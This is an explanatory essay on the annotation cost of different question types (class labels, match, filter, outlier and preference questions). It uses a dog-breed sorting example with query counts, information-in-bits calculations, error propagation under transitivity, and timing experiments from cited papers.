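# Match questions, outlier questions and class labels: what each costs in human annotation

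## The questions an annotator can be asked

Data annotation means adding information to raw material, such as photographs, recordings or text, so that a machine-learning model can learn from it. Developers also test finished models by comparing their outputs with annotators' answers. Some annotators are specialists or in-house staff, but many are crowd workers, who do small tasks on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually for a few cents each. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) traces how image researchers moved from in-house annotators to crowd workers because in-house annotators could name the main object in hundreds of pictures, but not in millions.

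The best-known annotation task is naming what is in a picture, but people can also answer other questions about the picture, some of them much easier. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 60 methods of active learning, in which software chooses the next question for a person. In most of these methods people give the class of a single item, but in some they compare items.

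Suppose a team has 1,000 unsorted photographs of dogs, ten for each of 100 breeds, and wants to know the breed in each photograph. The team could ask an annotator five kinds of question.

| Question type | Wording for the dog photographs | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Class-label question | Which of these 100 breeds is this dog? | One breed name |
| Match question | Are these two dogs of the same breed? | Yes or no |
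| Filter question | Which of these photographs show a Norfolk terrier? | Any of the photographs, or none |
| Outlier question | Which of these dogs does not belong with the rest? | One photograph |
| Preference comparison | Which of these two dogs looks older? | One of the two photographs |

### Labels, matches and filters

A class-label question requires the most knowledge, because the annotator has to tell 100 breeds apart and name each one correctly. Kovashka and colleagues point out that even telling a violin from a viola can take detailed knowledge, and that projects with such fine distinctions need an extra step to train and test their workers. Once all 1,000 photographs are correctly labelled, anyone can work out which of them match. But a label doesn't record how sure the annotator was, or whether the dog is typical or borderline for its breed.

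An annotator can answer a match question without knowing the names of the classes. AIhub's *Crowdsourced clustering via active querying* (2024) points out that experts who can name dog breeds are rare and expensive, while ordinary crowd workers can compare two photographs. In *Active clustering for labeling training data*, Lutz, de Panafieu and colleagues credit Maria Laura Maag, a Nokia engineer, with proposing the approach to them. It appeals to them because annotators don't have to learn the classes before they start.

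The task requires some expertise, although AIhub describes it as requiring none. Norfolk and Norwich terriers look much alike, but the Norfolk's ears fold over and the Norwich's stand up. A worker who doesn't know that ears matter here, and that coat colour often doesn't, will call them a match.

A "yes" shows that two photographs belong to the same class, but not which class. A "no" is much less informative because it rules out only that pair. Each photograph matches only nine of the other 999, so if the team drew pairs at random, fewer than one in a hundred would match and the workers would spend nearly all their time answering "no".

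A filter question needs knowledge of only one breed at a time, and a reference photograph can often supply it. Photographs that the annotator marks are named immediately, but each unmarked photograph loses only one of its 100 possible names. The method therefore depends on good candidates, meaning guesses that a search engine or a model makes before any person looks. Without candidates, an annotator would have to go through the dog team's whole pile 100 times, once per breed. In Kovashka and colleagues' example, researchers collect pictures of violins by searching the web for "violin", "fiddle" or "orchestra" and then having crowd workers check the results. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images, was built this way. Places, a collection of scene photographs, was checked twice with opposite wording. One set of workers selected the pictures that fitted a category, and another set picked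 out any of those that did not fit.

### Outliers

A worker who sees two poodles and a beagle and picks the beagle as the outlier has in effect answered three match questions: the poodles match each other, and neither matches the beagle. The worker doesn't need to know the breed names, only which differences count.

The answer can be read that way only if someone built the batch so that all but one of the dogs share a breed. Three photographs drawn at random from the 1,000 will show three different breeds about 97% of the time. The worker still has to pick an outlier and will go by general resemblance.

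Psychologists use the outlier question in this looser sense. For *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), Mechanical Turk workers saw photographs of three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, considered each of the three pairs, and chose the object least similar to the other two. The researchers gathered about 1.45 million such judgments. No answer is right or wrong. A pick means that the two remaining objects are more like each other than either is like the third, so it gives relative similarity without assigning any object to a class.

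People agree far more often on which of three images is the outlier when only two of them share a class. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) measured 89% agreement on these questions, compared with 66% when all three images came from one category and about 62% when they came from broadly different categories. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

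Even with a well-built batch, the annotator has to know what "belong" refers to, because one poodle might be the only dog on a beach. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by naming an aspect, such as pose, lighting or background, each time they showed three images. Five annotators judged each case, and an aspect was thrown out if three or more of them chose "can't tell". For the dogs, the question could be "Which dog is of a different breed?", with an option for workers to say that they can't see one.

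### Three questions that go by the name "pairwise"

Researchers use "pairwise comparison" for both match questions and preference comparisons, sometimes in the same paper, though the two have little in common except that the annotator sees two items. *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks* (Bain, Rashidi and Chrastil, 2026) trains one model to predict which of two faces is older and another to predict whether two pictures belong to the same class, and calls both pairwise learning.

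*Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) distinguishes match questions from ranking questions. If the dog problem is reduced to two classes, poodle and not poodle, a match question asks whether two photographs belong to the same class, and swapping the photographs doesn't change the answer. A ranking question asks which photograph is more likely to show a poodle. Swapping the photographs reverses the answer, and the annotator gives the same kind of answer whether the pair contains two poodles, one or none.

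An annotator can be asked whether two dogs have the same label, poodle or not poodle, and also which dog is more poodle-like. The two answers together can settle more than either could alone. If the labels differ and both answers are right, the more poodle-like dog is the poodle. If the labels are the same, the answers don't show whether both dogs are poodles or neither is.

Tate and colleagues' mathematics also shows a limit of match answers. The standard formula for estimating a classifier's error from match answers divides by π₊ − π₋, where π₊ is the share of poodles and π₋ is the share of other dogs, so it fails when the two shares are equal. This is because match answers sort the photographs into two piles, and if the piles are the same size, there is no way to tell from the answers which one holds the poodles.

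A preference comparison orders two items by a quality such as age, sharpness or helpfulness. Annotators need a shared idea of that quality but don't need classes. The answer doesn't give the size of the difference or the absolute level, so "the left one is older" could describe two puppies or two elderly dogs. Knowing which dog looks older doesn't help the team sorting by breed.

*Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) studies a third task, in which the annotator sees one item and chooses the better fit of two candidate classes. For example, the annotator might be asked whether a dog is more like a Norfolk terrier or a Norwich terrier. They must know those two breeds but can ignore the other 98. The answer only ranks the two breeds for that photograph, and both may be wrong, since the dog could be a beagle. When the candidate labels are themselves pieces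 of writing, this task is hard to distinguish from a preference comparison. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses the better of two summaries of *Snow White*. This compares two labels for one story, but it is also a preference between two texts, which is the form human judgments take in language model training.

### From matching pairs to named breeds

Match answers become much more useful once a computer combines them. If workers have said that photograph A matches photograph B and that B matches photograph C, then A matches C by transitivity, and nobody needs to ask about that pair. Similarly, if A matches B but B does not match C, then A does not match C. If B matches neither A nor C, the answers don't determine whether A and C are the same breed.

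Lutz and colleagues' software keeps track of these inferences and skips any question whose answer already follows from them. In one simple version, workers compare each new photograph with one member of each existing group in turn until someone says the two match. If nobody does, the photograph starts a new group.

The resulting groups have no names, so an expert looks at each one and names it once, and the name applies to every photograph in it. If the crowd answers every question correctly, the expert supplies 100 labels instead of 1,000.

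When annotators answer wrongly, transitivity spreads the mistake. A wrong class label affects one photograph, but a single false "yes" between a Norfolk and a Norwich terrier can merge the two groups, and the name the expert gives the merged group is then wrong for about ten photographs. False "no" answers split a breed into several groups, which does less harm because the expert can give each group the same name. AIhub reports such a split in a trial with real crowd workers, where poodles with different haircuts ended up in separate groups.

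If workers match A with B and B with C, but then say that A and C differ, at least one of the three answers must be wrong. Detecting errors this way requires asking about A and C, whereas inferring that answer by transitivity saves a question. In *Crowdsourced Clustering via Active Querying*, Chen, Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi instead ask one worker after another about the same pair until the share of yes answers is clearly above or below one half. Their method allows different error rates for missing a true match and reporting a false one, and requires only that both rates be below 50%.

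### Four measures of cost

Whether a match question is cheaper than a class label depends on what one counts. Theorists mostly count questions, while practical projects are limited by hours or money. Herde and colleagues note that traditional work on active learning assumes every answer costs the same, although comparing two items is often easier than choosing among many classes. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for wildlife data, also criticises the assumption of fixed costs and recommends setting the budget in expert time. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, human labels cost about 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled the full pool of 25,974 comments for $28.

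The third measure is the error rate. When nobody knows the true answers, researchers often measure how much annotators agree instead. The fourth measure is the performance of the model trained on the annotators' answers, which is usually what the buyer of the annotation cares about.

Researchers compare questions with different kinds of answer by counting the information each answer gives in bits. The answer to a yes/no question gives one bit if yes and no are equally likely, and far less if the answer was nearly certain in advance. A breed name out of 100 equally common breeds gives about 6.6 bits. The information rate is the number of bits gained per second of an annotator's time.

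A type of question that does better on one measure can easily do worse on another. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed crowd workers on three tasks about whether words are positive or negative. They then used human data to simulate annotators and counted the answers a model needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total working time.

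| Task | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needs fewer than half as many answers as picking, but picking takes slightly less time. Both do much better than plain labels, though the accuracy test used simulated annotators, which don't get tired as real ones do.

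Errors also affect the other measures. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the number of times a question must be repeated grows with the inverse square of the workers' margin over guessing. A crowd that is right 60% of the time needs roughly six times as many repeats as one that is right 75% of the time, so an easy question that people often get wrong can cost more than a hard one they get right. Herde and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing study in which raising the pay from 10 to 25 cents a question improved the answers. They also warn that constantly answering the same type of question may annoy annotators and affect the results. This is a concern for any scheme that replaces a few hard questions with thousands of quick ones.

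Model performance can improve without any change in human effort. Bain and colleagues raised accuracy on a ten-class image task by up to 5.2% by training on same-or-different pairs instead of single labelled images, using 500 to 2,000 labelled examples. They built the pairs from the dataset's existing class labels. No annotator answered a match question, so the gain is not evidence that match answers take less effort to collect.

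## How many answers each question needs, in theory

The number of answers is the easiest of the four costs to calculate. Suppose the dog team already has one example photograph of each of its 100 breeds. A worker compares a new photograph with the examples one at a time and stops at the first match. If the breeds are equally common, the match is equally likely to come at any example, so the worker answers 50.5 questions on average. For k classes the average is (k + 1)/2, or roughly k/2. Lahouti, Kostina and Hassibi (2021), in *How to Query An Oracle?*, start from this count and look for ways to reduce it.

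Matching therefore saves time only if a class label takes longer than about k/2 match answers. If a match answer takes two seconds, placing a photograph by matching takes 11 seconds with 10 breeds and 101 seconds with 100. An expert who names the breed in ten seconds is slightly faster than a worker comparing the photograph with 10 examples, and ten times faster than a worker comparing it with 100.

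Matching compares a little less well with labeling over the whole collection, because someone still has to name the finished groups. If workers build the groups from scratch, trying the oldest group first, all 1,000 photographs take 50,400 answers, of which 49,500 are "no" and 900 are "yes". That saves the expert 900 labels, with 56 answers replacing each one. At two seconds an answer, this takes almost two minutes per label saved, and few labels take an expert that long. But if an expert's hour costs ten times as much as a crowd worker's, matching is cheaper whenever a label takes more than about 11 seconds. The price and scarcity of experts are therefore much stronger reasons than speed to match many classes this way.

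Choosing the pairs more cleverly doesn't help much if the team knows nothing about the photographs in advance. Black, Mazumdar and Saha (2025) note in *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* that any method that uses only match questions needs a number of them proportional to n × k to sort n items into k classes.

Uneven class sizes reduce the number of questions if workers try the largest classes first. If one breed makes up 90% of the photographs and the other 99 share the rest equally, a worker who tries the common breed first needs about 6 questions per photograph, compared with about 95 for one who tries it last. Many real collections follow something like Zipf's law, under which the second-largest class is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of the size, and so on. With 100 such classes, starting from the largest takes about 19 questions. The team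 doesn't have to know the sizes beforehand, because Lahouti and colleagues' software re-sorts the examples as the groups grow.

### Bits per answer

Labeling with match questions takes many answers because most of them are predictable. A breed label gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits if all 100 breeds are equally common, and less otherwise. A yes/no answer that is "yes" with probability q gives −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits. With equally common breeds, two photographs drawn at random match with probability 1/100, so the answer gives about 0.08 bits. Even if no two answers gave overlapping information, it would take about 82 of them to equal one label.

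Comparing a photograph with one example after another is somewhat more efficient, at 0.13 bits per answer, because each "no" rules out a breed. When only two breeds are left, the next answer provides a full bit. Ideal yes/no questions would provide a full bit every time by splitting the remaining breeds in half, so about seven would be enough. "Do its ears fold over?" is closer to that ideal than a match question, which can test only one breed at a time.

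### Starting from a good guess

A candidate makes the answer less predictable and lets the worker check the most likely class first. Suppose a model guesses the breed and is right with probability p. The worker first compares the photograph with an example of that breed, and goes through the other 99 breeds only if the guess is wrong. With 100 breeds, this takes 1 + 50(1 − p) questions on average, which is 26 if the model is right half the time and 6 if it is right 90% of the time.

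An annotator who knows the classes can replace a wrong guess with the right class. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call this a correction question in *Active Label Correction for Semantic Segmentation with Foundation Models*. Their task, semantic segmentation, is to give every pixel of an image a class. The annotator sees an image with one pixel marked, a pretrained model's guess at its class, and a list of the possible classes, and gives a label only if the guess is wrong.

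Kim and colleagues assume that choosing one of L options costs log₂ L. Accepting the guess is a choice between two options and costs 1, while correcting it costs log₂ L. The average cost is p + (1 − p) log₂ L, so compared with a plain class-label question the annotator saves a share of

p(1 − 1/log₂ L).

With two classes, the saving is zero, because rejecting one class identifies the other. As the number of classes grows, the saving approaches p, the share of guesses that are right. With 100 classes, the saving is 42% if half the guesses are right and 76% if 90% are.

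To check the formula, Kim and colleagues gave 20 volunteers the same 20 images with 20 possible classes. Ten volunteers answered correction questions, with half of the guesses right, and the other ten answered plain class-label questions. The correction questions took 4.76 seconds each and the plain ones 6.31, so a correction question took 75% as long as a plain one, while the formula predicts 62%. Both groups were right 95% of the time, so there is no sign that the volunteers accepted wrong guesses without checking them, though each group gave only 200 answers.

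The formula leaves out the time an annotator spends reading and rejecting a wrong guess before choosing a label. If both groups took equally long to choose a label, the two averages imply that checking a guess took about 1.6 seconds. At that speed, correction questions save time only if more than about a quarter of the guesses are right. In the paper's main experiment on PASCAL, a standard set of photographs, 27% were right, because the software was set to pick pixels where the guess looked doubtful. The formula gives a saving of 21%, but the timings imply about 2%. This is a rough estimate from two small groups, but it suggests that a team should measure p on the items it will send to annotators rather than on the whole collection.

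### Bits are not seconds

Kim and colleagues took their measure of annotation effort from *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2020). In that scheme, the model guesses an image's class once, and an annotator says only whether the guess is right. Hu and colleagues count that answer as 1 bit and a full label among ImageNet's 1,000 classes as about 10 bits. In support, they cite an estimate that a full label takes about a minute, which they consider more than ten times the work of a yes-or-no answer.

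That may be fair for ImageNet, but bits measure the information in an answer, not the annotator's effort. "Is it day or night?" and "Is this a Norfolk or a Norwich terrier?" can each give one bit, but the terrier question takes much longer to answer. A random match answer among 100 breeds gives 0.08 bits, and the worker still has to look at both photographs. Even if a label takes a minute, plain matching against 1,000 examples would need about 500 answers, and each would have to take 0.12 seconds to be as fast as labeling.

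Which method appears to need less annotation can depend on whether it is measured in bits or in answers. Henkel, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Cost Efficient Active Learning for Content Based Image Retrieval*, trained models to find similar images in a collection of overhead views with 21 types of land use. They counted each match answer as 1 bit and each label as log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. The model trained on matches reached its best accuracy after 2,500 bits, while the one trained on labels needed more than 4,000 bits to reach its best. Those totals correspond to 2,500 matches and a little over 900 labels. Henkel and colleagues didn't time either task, but matching would have saved annotators time only if a match took less than roughly 36% as long as a label.

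A match answer can give less than one bit. Only about 5% of the pairs in that collection match, so an answer about a random pair gives about 0.29 bits on average. Henkel and colleagues' software raised this amount by choosing pairs that the model was unsure about.

### Showing several items at once

In Lahouti and colleagues' triplet question, a worker looks at three photographs and says which belong together, so one answer can settle three comparisons. There are five possible answers: all three match, one of the three pairs matches, or all three differ. Because "all differ" is allowed, nobody has to build the batch in advance, as they would for an outlier question. With 100 equally common breeds, an answer about three random photographs provides about 0.24 bits, three times as much as an answer about a random pair.

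How much of this the team can use depends on which photographs share a question. The simplest plan is to show a new photograph with examples of two breeds, then with the next two, and so on until it matches. This halves the number of questions but wastes one of the three comparisons each time, because the team already knows that the two examples differ. For b photographs batched this way, only b − 1 of the b(b − 1)/2 comparisons are new.

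Another plan is to shuffle the pile, cut it into batches and send them all out together. The software merges the photographs that match, puts one from each merged group back in the pile, and shuffles again. All the comparisons in a batch can then be informative, and in a large pile the number of questions per photograph falls to about 2k/(b(b − 1)). Doubling a large batch therefore cuts the questions to about a quarter, compared with about half under the simpler plan. But the software doesn't keep track of the "no" answers, so it may ask for the same comparison twice. This makes random batches worse than the simpler plan for pairs and triplets, and better only from about four photographs per batch.

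Lahouti and colleagues' best method for triplets avoids both kinds of waste. It works like a circular railway with a station for each breed:

1. Each station has an example of its breed and a tray that can hold one photograph.
2. At each station a worker sees the example and two unplaced photographs. One has travelled from the previous station and the other comes from the tray. If either is missing, the software takes a new one from the pile.
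3. The software files any photograph that matches the example. If only one matches, the other travels on to the next station.
4. If the two unplaced photographs match each other but not the example, the software joins them and sends them on as one.
5. If nothing matches, the photograph that has visited more stations travels on. The other goes into the next station's tray and waits for the next circuit.

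A photograph that has been through more stations has fewer possible breeds left, so it is more likely to match at the next one. The tray separates two photographs the worker has just found to be different, so the next question doesn't compare them again. Lahouti and colleagues calculated that this takes about 0.2k triplet questions per photograph when the classes are equally common.

| Method | Questions per photograph | 10 classes | 100 classes |
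|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one example at a time | (k + 1)/2 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Triplets, two examples at a time | (k + 2)/4 | 3 | 25.5 |
| Triplets in random batches | k²/(3k − 1) | 3.4 | 33.4 |
| Triplets on the circular route | about 0.2k | about 2 | about 20 |

If a triplet takes one and a half times as long as a pair, as it did in Lahouti and colleagues' small trial, 20 triplets take as long as 30 pairs. That cuts the working time for 100 breeds by about 40%, so matching is faster if a label takes longer than 30 match answers, rather than 50. The number of triplets needed still grows in proportion to k, so they don't make matching practical when there are thousands of classes and no candidates.

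### Rounds, counts and groupings

Another drawback of the circular route is that each question depends on the answer to the one before, so a thousand crowd workers can't easily share the job. Theorists measure this dependence by counting rounds, where a round is a set of questions that the team sends out together. The team can use all the answers it has received to write the next set.

If the team must send all its questions in one round, it has to ask about practically every pair, or about 500 billion questions for a million photographs. At the other extreme, it can compare one unsorted photograph with all the other unsorted ones in one round, set aside the group it finds, and repeat. That takes far fewer questions but 99 rounds for 100 breeds.

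Black and colleagues found what lies between. Their method divides the items into small piles and asks about every pair within each pile. It then takes one item from each group found, puts these together and repeats the procedure. With r rounds, the number of questions grows in proportion to

n^(1 + 1/(2^r − 1)) × k^(1 − 1/(2^r − 1)).

Ignoring constant factors, sorting a million photographs into 100 breeds takes a trillion questions in one round, 2.2 billion in two, 370 million in three, and 100 million with unlimited rounds. Black and colleagues proved that no method that chooses its questions by fixed rules can do substantially better.

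Choosing some of the questions at random can. Chakrabarty, Dudeja and Saulpic (2026), in *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity*, need only three rounds to get close to the minimum. For the million photographs, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

- **Round 1.** Workers compare every pair in a random sample of √(nk) = 10,000 photographs, which takes 50 million questions. A somewhat larger sample would almost certainly include every breed that has at least √(n/k) = 100 photographs.
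- **Round 2.** Workers compare all the other photographs with one example of each breed found so far. This takes at most 100 million questions and completes those breeds.
- **Round 3.** The photographs left over all belong to rare breeds with fewer than 100 photographs each, so there are at most 10,000 of them. Workers compare every pair, which takes up to another 50 million questions.

Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that random choice brings no such gain with only two rounds. Their three-round method also requires the team to know roughly how many breeds there are. If the team doesn't know, the method needs a fourth round to find out how common the small breeds are.

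Both papers also cover questions about larger sets, which can have two kinds of answer. Suppose a worker sees photographs of two poodles, a beagle and a pug. The answer to a strong subset question is the full grouping, with the poodles together and the beagle and the pug each on their own. The answer to a weak subset question is only the number of breeds, which is three. With two photographs, the two kinds of answer are equivalent, because the number of breeds shows whether the photographs match.

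A set of b photographs contains b(b − 1)/2 pairs, so asking about b photographs at a time can cut the number of questions by a factor of at most about b². Black and colleagues showed that strong questions achieve this reduction and that weak ones nearly do, as long as the sets are not too large. In a single round, the limit is about √n photographs per question. With enough rounds, it is about √k, or 10 photographs for 100 breeds, and the total is roughly one question per photograph, multiplied by logarithmic factors. Chakrabarty and colleagues get similar totals in three rounds, or in four if the number of breeds is unknown.

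Black and colleagues recommend weak questions partly because they are simpler to answer. That is plausible for a computer that has to transmit the answer, but less so for a person. Someone who counts the breeds among ten dogs has to group the dogs mentally, but reports only the number. An answer of "seven" also doesn't show which dogs the worker may have confused.

*Efficient Human Computation* (Gilad-Bachrach, Bar-Hillel and Ein-Dor, 2009) covers the case where annotators invent their own class names, as people might when they sort photographs of strangers. One person's "duck" may be another's "goat", so a label shows only which items that person put together. The labels are more useful when each person sees many items relative to the number of classes. If there are 100 breeds and each worker sorts 10 photographs, most workers will see few matches or none. In a large collection, any method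 then needs at least 5.5 labels per photograph, and the paper's simplest method needs about 21. If each worker sorts 1,000 photographs, the same method needs only about 1.1. Giving a few people long jobs is therefore much more efficient than giving many people short ones, provided that each person stays consistent.

### How one wrong match spreads

All these counts assume that annotators make no mistakes. In Lahouti and colleagues' own trial, volunteers had an error rate of about 10%, even after seeing five sample photographs of each of six dog breeds.

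Workers have more chances to make a mistake when they compare a photograph with more examples. Suppose they always recognise a true match but wrongly say "yes" to 1% of the other pairs. With 10 breeds, about 4% of the photographs end up under the wrong breed. With 100 breeds, about 37% do, because workers (if they make no mistakes) compare each photograph with about 50 wrong examples on average before reaching the right one. Real mistakes would be less evenly spread, since few people confuse a terrier with a Great Dane, but the error rate for look-alike breeds could be even higher.

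Transitivity makes some of these mistakes much worse. If the software has a group of ten Norfolk terriers and a group of ten Norwich terriers, and the first answer comparing a terrier from each is a false "yes", it treats all 100 pairs between the groups as matches and never asks about the other 99.

The damage from a wrong answer depends on the order of the questions. If workers add one photograph at a time by comparing it with a fixed example, a wrong "yes" puts a single Norwich terrier among the Norfolks. That makes 19 pairs wrong: ten false matches with the Norfolks and nine missing matches with the other Norwiches. Random batches are riskier because each photograph returned to the pile may represent a whole group, so a late mistake merges whole groups.

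Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, worked out these effects for database records, where the question is whether two records describe the same thing. If only one answer is wrong, a false match affects only the two groups involved, however many other groups there are. A false "no" can split a group. With ten photographs of one breed, separating one from the rest makes nine pairs wrong, and splitting them in half makes 25 wrong.

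When every item is compared with one fixed item, each wrong answer can cut off only one item. Asking in random order links items in chains, and a wrong answer in the middle of a chain can separate many items. Gui and Shen simulated 100 records of the same thing, with 10% of the answers wrong. The fixed-item order wrongly separated 17% of the pairs, and random order wrongly separated 46%.

Many teams start with the most similar pairs instead. If mistakes are equally likely on every pair, this can be worse than either of the other orders because it tends to build long chains. But similar pairs are easier to judge. On real citation records, a small language model misjudged 2.2% of the pairs that this order relied on and 8.4% of those that the fixed-item order relied on. Starting with similar pairs gave the fewest wrong results within a single group, but that advantage disappeared when Gui and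 Shen spread the same number of errors evenly over the pairs. A team can tell which case applies by checking whether its workers' mistakes fall on the less similar pairs.

### What repeated questions cost

The usual remedy is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. If workers judge independently and wrongly say "yes" 1% of the time, then with 100 breeds, a majority vote of three cuts the share of misplaced photographs from 37% to about 1.5%. It also triples the number of answers needed, to about 150 per photograph.

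Most of those answers are unnecessary, because nearly all of them are "no", and a mistaken "no" usually does less harm than a mistaken "yes". If the team asks two more people only after a "yes", and accepts the match if at least one of them agrees, it needs only about 53 answers per photograph, and about 1% of the photographs end up in the wrong place.

The inverse-square growth in Chen and colleagues' analysis of a single pair also holds for the whole collection. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2017) proved that if each answer is wrong with probability p, sorting n items into k classes takes a number of questions at least proportional to nk/(1 − 2p)². Its best method came within a factor of log n of this minimum but took too long to compute, and its faster method needed many more questions. *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit* (Xia and Huang,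 2022) gave a practical method that needs about n(k + log n)/(1 − 2p)² questions, plus a term that hardly grows with n, and proved that this is close to the best possible. With 100 classes, log n is small next to k, so errors increase the number of questions mostly through the factor 1/(1 − 2p)².

Teo, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Asymptotically Optimal Active Clustering Through Pairwise Observations*, have in mind hospital records, where merging two patients' records could be dangerous. In their analysis, lowering the risk of any mistake in the final grouping a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, only about doubles the number of questions, provided that every repeat gives an independent answer. They also proved that the wrong groupings hardest to rule out differ from the right one by a single merger or split, so it makes sense to repeat questions about pairs that could join two groups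 or divide one.

But repeated answers to the same question are often not independent. If a Norwich terrier's ears lie flat in the photograph, the tenth worker will probably make the same mistake as the first. Mazumdar and Saha therefore assume that asking again about the same pair always gets the same answer. They found that majority voting sometimes increased the errors in several real sets of answers from Mechanical Turk.

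In that case it is better to ask about a different photograph than to ask a different worker. *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries* (2021) describes a method that keeps several members of each group, compares a new item with all of them, and takes the majority answer, so that one misleading photograph can't determine the result. But with five examples of each of 100 breeds, the average rises from about 50 answers per photograph to about 250. The method also works only if each breed has enough photographs. A breed with just two has only one pair to ask about, and if workers always get that pair wrong, repeating the question won't correct the error.

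## Experiments that time match questions against class labels

To tell whether matching saves time, a team needs to know how long a label and a match answer each take, but few experiments measure both. Lahouti and colleagues gave volunteers both kinds of question about the same set of dog photographs, but reported only how the times compared. Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Towards Professional Level Crowd Annotation of Expert Domain Data*, compared the two for accuracy but not speed. Most other researchers have tested only one kind of question, so comparing their results also means comparing different people and different pictures.

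### How a longer list slows down a label

In *Enhancing Cost Efficiency in Active Learning with Candidate Set Query*, Gwon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) timed how long annotators took to choose a class label from lists of different lengths. They divided 44 annotators into four groups of 11 and gave everyone the same 20 photographs, from a standard collection with classes such as apple, bed and wolf. Only the number of class names differed between the groups, and every list included the correct name.

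The last two columns of this table apply the break-even rule. They show the average number of match answers that would replace one label, and the longest each answer could take without making matching slower than labeling.

| Names on the list | Seconds per label | Labels correct | Match answers needed | Break-even time per match answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 100% | 2.5 | 1.4 seconds |
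| 8 | 4.6 | 98.5% | 4.5 | 1.0 seconds |
| 16 | 5.8 | 99.5% | 8.5 | 0.7 seconds |
| 32 | 8.3 | 95.5% | 16.5 | 0.5 seconds |

Gwon and colleagues report 5.20 and 6.94 seconds per label for 8 and 16 names, but their own totals for the 20 photographs give the lower figures shown here. They left out the annotator in each group whose time was furthest from the average, so each row covers ten people and 200 answers.

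Matching is slower than picking the class name at every list length in the table. Kim and colleagues' timings implied that people take about 1.6 seconds to check a suggested class name, and comparing two photographs is unlikely to be much quicker. At that speed, matching a photograph against 32 classes takes 26 seconds, three times as long as picking the name.

Gwon and colleagues conclude that the time for a label grows with the logarithm of the number of names, but a straight line fits the four averages slightly better. Under a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the list would add the same amount of time, but the three doublings added 1.1, 1.3 and 2.5 seconds. With 100 names, the curve predicts about 11 seconds per label and the straight line about 20. Matching would still be slower in both cases, because it would take about 50 answers.

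The experiment was meant to support a different way of saving time, which is to shorten the list. In Gwon and colleagues' scheme, a model picks the likeliest classes, and the annotator chooses one of them or "none of the above". Only after "none of the above" does the annotator see the remaining classes. If the effort is logarithmic, a list of k names out of L is worth showing when the chance that it includes the right one is greater than

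log₂(k + 1) / log₂ L.

For four names out of 100, that chance is 35%. The model lists more names when its confidence is lower, and in simulations with 1,000 classes the scheme cut the calculated effort by 48%. But nobody timed the second step, in which an annotator who has rejected the short list must search the long one.

### When people don't know the classes

Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, tested workers on classes almost anyone can tell apart, such as apple and wolf, and on harder ones. They collected 2,680 labels from 67 Mechanical Turk workers, who could look at example photographs of each class before choosing. They didn't report how long the labels took.

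| Classes | Number of classes | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods | 16 | 76% |
| Vertebrates | 18 | 72% |
| Insects and fungi | 13 | 65% |
| Dog breeds | 19 | 43% |

The length of the list explains little of this. Workers did much worse with 19 dog breeds than with 18 kinds of vertebrate, and the shortest list had the second-lowest score. Liao and colleagues also give a figure of 70% for a set of 100 classes. They divided the classes into six groups of similar things, tested workers on each group, and combined the results, so no worker chose from all 100 names.

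The choice of workers made a large difference too. When Liao and colleagues gave the insects and fungi to 11 annotators on their own university's annotation system, 91% of the labels were correct. A team whose crowd workers label badly could try better workers before changing the question.

Repeating a label question, like repeating a match question, helps less than it might seem. Liao and colleagues simulated workers whose wrong answers were spread evenly over the other classes, and workers who confused the same classes that real workers did. Reaching the same accuracy took many more labels per photograph with the second group. Even when a model helped combine the answers, the labels for up to 31% of the dog photographs were still too uncertain to accept, and Liao and colleagues suggest passing such photographs to experts.

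### Two photographs or three

Lahouti and colleagues' trial comes closest to timing match questions directly against class labels. Volunteers worked in groups of five on photographs of six dog breeds, with 50 photographs in each test. In some tests they compared two photographs at a time, and in others three. In one test they saw seven photographs, one of a new dog and one of each of the six breeds. This last question serves as a class-label question, with pictures in place of breed names.

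How long volunteers took to answer depended mostly on how many photographs they had to look at. A triplet took almost 50% longer than a pair, and the question with seven photographs took slightly less than three and a half times as long as a pair. Lahouti and colleagues suggest that the seven-photograph question was a little quicker than expected because its six examples stayed the same throughout.

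If time is proportional to the number of photographs, pairs and picture menus take equally long. With k breeds, the menu shows k + 1 photographs at once. Pair matching takes (k + 1)/2 questions on average and shows two photographs each time, for the same total of k + 1. For six breeds, both methods show seven photographs. Triplets are slightly faster, because two triplets are enough on average, and they show six photographs.

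Splitting a label into match questions saves no time for annotators who have to look at examples anyway, and it wastes time for those who know the breeds, because reading names is much faster than studying pictures. Gwon and colleagues' annotators took only 2.4 times as long with 32 names as with four. The trial was small, though, and Lahouti and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from it.

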